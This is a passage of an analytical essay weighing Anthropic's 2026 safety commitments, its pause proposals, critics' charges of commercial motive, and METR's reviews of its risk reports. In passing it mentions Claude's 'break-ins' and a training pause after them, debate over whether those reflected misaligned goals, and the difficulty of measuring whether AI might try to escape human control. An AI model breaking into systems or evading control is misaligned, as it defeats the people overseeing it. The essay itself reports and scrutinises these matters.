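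Howard's rule wouldn't freeze the frontier, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. It would also give that model to the careless developers Anthropic worries about. But Anthropic could have adopted the first half of the rule alone, so Howard's objection is harder to answer than Giansiracusa's. By March, Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview, a model the public had not yet heard of. In November, Anthropic began testing a 14-day wait on itself, which is a very short version of what Howard had asked for.

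In an article on Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf says he thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He argues that everything in Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, for instance by requiring rivals to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. He also argues that the company will revise the plan whenever it gets in the way, for which the February rewrite is a precedent.

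The harshest criticism came on 18 November. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates were among the signatories of a statement calling for limits on Anthropic's political influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accused the company of having "two faces" by warning of extinction in public while privately boasting to investors that self-improvement was its competitive advantage.

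This has some support. In a leaked 2023 investor presentation, Anthropic promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". By 2026, however, Anthropic was hiding very little. It opened the June report by describing how it was delegating AI development to AI systems, and its share-sale filing is public. The company stresses the danger when it addresses policymakers and the advantage when it addresses investors, but both groups can read both documents.

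### One premise, two decisions

The February change and the June request rest on the same premise, although Anthropic first gave up a promise to pause and then asked for the option of a pause. In February, the company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Favaro and Clark made almost the same argument in June.

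Few critics mention that an appendix to the February policy contains promises that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are as good as theirs.

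Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to know whether either situation applied. It cannot inspect its rivals' safeguards or their unreleased models. The verification systems it asked for in June would supply that information and so fill a gap in its own policy. The company had set out the problem in February, which is good evidence that the June report was more than publicity for the listing.

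Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". It gave up a firm promise in order to guard against a hypothetical problem, and the new position also suited its business.

### The race to the top

Amodei defends staying in the race as part of a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier shows that safe practices are possible and puts pressure on the others to copy them. For example, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

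Rivals have sometimes followed Anthropic's lead on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and OpenAI promised to have embedded evaluators after Anthropic committed to them. But GovAI worried in February that rivals might also copy Anthropic when it loosens its rules.

Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, which works best for the leading company even though leading also speeds up everyone else. Nearly any commercial success also counts as a gain for safety under this theory, so outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's growth whether the company is following the theory or using it as an excuse. Its choices when safety and growth conflict are better evidence.

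### Is a pause "undesirable"?

In November, Amodei objected that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". The claim that it was infeasible is consistent with the June report, because nobody could yet verify a pause.

"Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it expected to pause if others verifiably did. Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first doesn't apply to the pause described in June, because labs in those states would have stopped too. The benefits are a reason to keep a pause short, and the possibility of building AI safely is a reason to pause if researchers need the time to learn how.

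His statement therefore makes sense if he was objecting to an indefinite or one-sided halt, but it contradicts what his company had published five months earlier if he was objecting to a temporary, verified pause. He didn't say which he meant. A reader who believed the June report could reasonably feel misled. Still, his essay also announced a delay to Anthropic's own training, so it would be odd to read it as simply a retreat to benefit investors.

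### What did it cost?

In October, Amodei argued publicly about this with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Calvin listed things Anthropic had done that didn't fit its warnings, including $500 billion in deals for compute, heavy spending on automating its own research, and the February policy change. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a configuration error rather than misaligned goals. The company later walked back the letter.

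Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before his September call, and that the policy change gave the company flexibility it needed. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He then listed actions that he said had helped safety and hurt the business. The company had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. It had supported a California law on AI safety when regulation was unpopular, filtered its models strictly for biological dangers, and fought with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude.

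A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if a purely commercial company wouldn't have made it, and Amodei conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on the list. Anthropic lost sales by holding back Mythos, but it gained a lot of publicity and could still use the model for its own research. The biological filters are more convincing evidence, because they annoy paying customers every day and attract little attention. The list also includes a gift of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the company, it would be worth about $48 billion at the May valuation, but it isn't evidence either way on whether Anthropic would accept a pause.

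Anthropic's most relevant sacrifices are those that slowed its own models: the training pause after the summer's break-ins and the later delay to its next model. No agreement required either. OpenAI had slowed some training too, but neither company waited for proof that the other had stopped. This supports the view that Anthropic means what it says about the danger. It also weakens the company's argument in February and June that slowing down alone achieves little, because if that were true, Anthropic would have had little reason to do it.

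The draft bill that leaked in October points the other way. Anthropic had shared it privately with a few congressional offices. According to Mowshowitz, it would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the June proposals into legal language, and that some of the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include (Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length). This reasonably explains what the draft left out, but not why it would have stopped states from going further. By the end of November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further. Criticism may have changed the company's mind, which is encouraging, but the company had asked for less in private than it was asking for in public.

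### The promised conversations

Favaro and Clark promised to hold conversations with outsiders and publish the results. Six months later, a news search found no published results. Anthropic may have published something that drew little coverage, may still be preparing it, or may have held the conversations in private.

Even so, the lack of any visible result counts against the company. This was the easiest promise in the June report to keep, and it needed no treaty, new technology or antitrust waiver. Amodei's essays and the staff letter in July kept people discussing the subject, but they came from people in the industry, and Favaro and Clark had written that people outside AI companies should be involved.

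Anthropic has done better with some of the goals that replaced its old pledge. One was to build an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the system on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal and marked it complete itself, so its record is weaker evidence than an outside review.

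### What outsiders found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of its own models, claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR reviewed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

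This agreement is worrying because limited ability is the one protection that Anthropic is working to remove. METR had been harsher about an earlier report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low in February.

METR's autumn work on research speed supported Anthropic's credibility. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast, so the June report's central claim was not just hype. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that finding with Amodei's calls for restraint. The contrast is fair, although most of the period METR measured came before his September essay.

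Anthropic's private account of its research speed in August was more dramatic than its public one. Examples it left out of its public risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Both omissions made Anthropic look less alarming. A company trying to create hype would have published the higher speed, so the omissions suggest that Anthropic was protecting its secrets and reputation more than advertising its power.

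Karpf doubts that reviewers like METR can be independent. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff to end up applying for their jobs, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. The October review is some evidence against this. Anthropic let METR publish its criticism in full, though it could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. But the review was light, and METR based it entirely on a document Anthropic had written.

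More access would help outside reviewers only up to a point. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check. Reviewers can therefore show that Anthropic's evidence is weak, but can't yet confirm that its models are safe.

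### When does the motive matter?

A company can profit from a proposal that is also right. If a firm that makes fire doors asks a city to require them in tall buildings, the city should check the firm's figures and get prices from other firms, but it shouldn't dismiss the risk of fire because the firm would profit. Similarly, Anthropic's share sale has no bearing on whether inspectors could detect a training run.

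Verification also makes motives less important. Under the pause Anthropic described, rivals could check whether the company had stopped, so they would not have to believe it was sincere. People who doubt Anthropic's motives have at least as much reason to want such checks as people who admire the company.

Anthropic's motive matters more where people have to take the company's word. They have to do so for much of the evidence, which comes from inside Anthropic, and for its prediction that it "would" pause if others did, which depends on its willingness to give up revenue when the time comes. The February rewrite is a reason to doubt that willingness, though the training delays are some evidence of it. Motive also matters in the details of a law, where a small change to a threshold could spare Anthropic and burden a competitor. Legislators can use the company's technical knowledge without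 letting it write those details.

Some of Anthropic's fiercest critics want much the same law. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and signed the November statement, wants the company to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Amodei, who asked Congress for a speed limit on self-improvement twelve days later, disagrees with him mainly about who should act first and whether to stop altogether.
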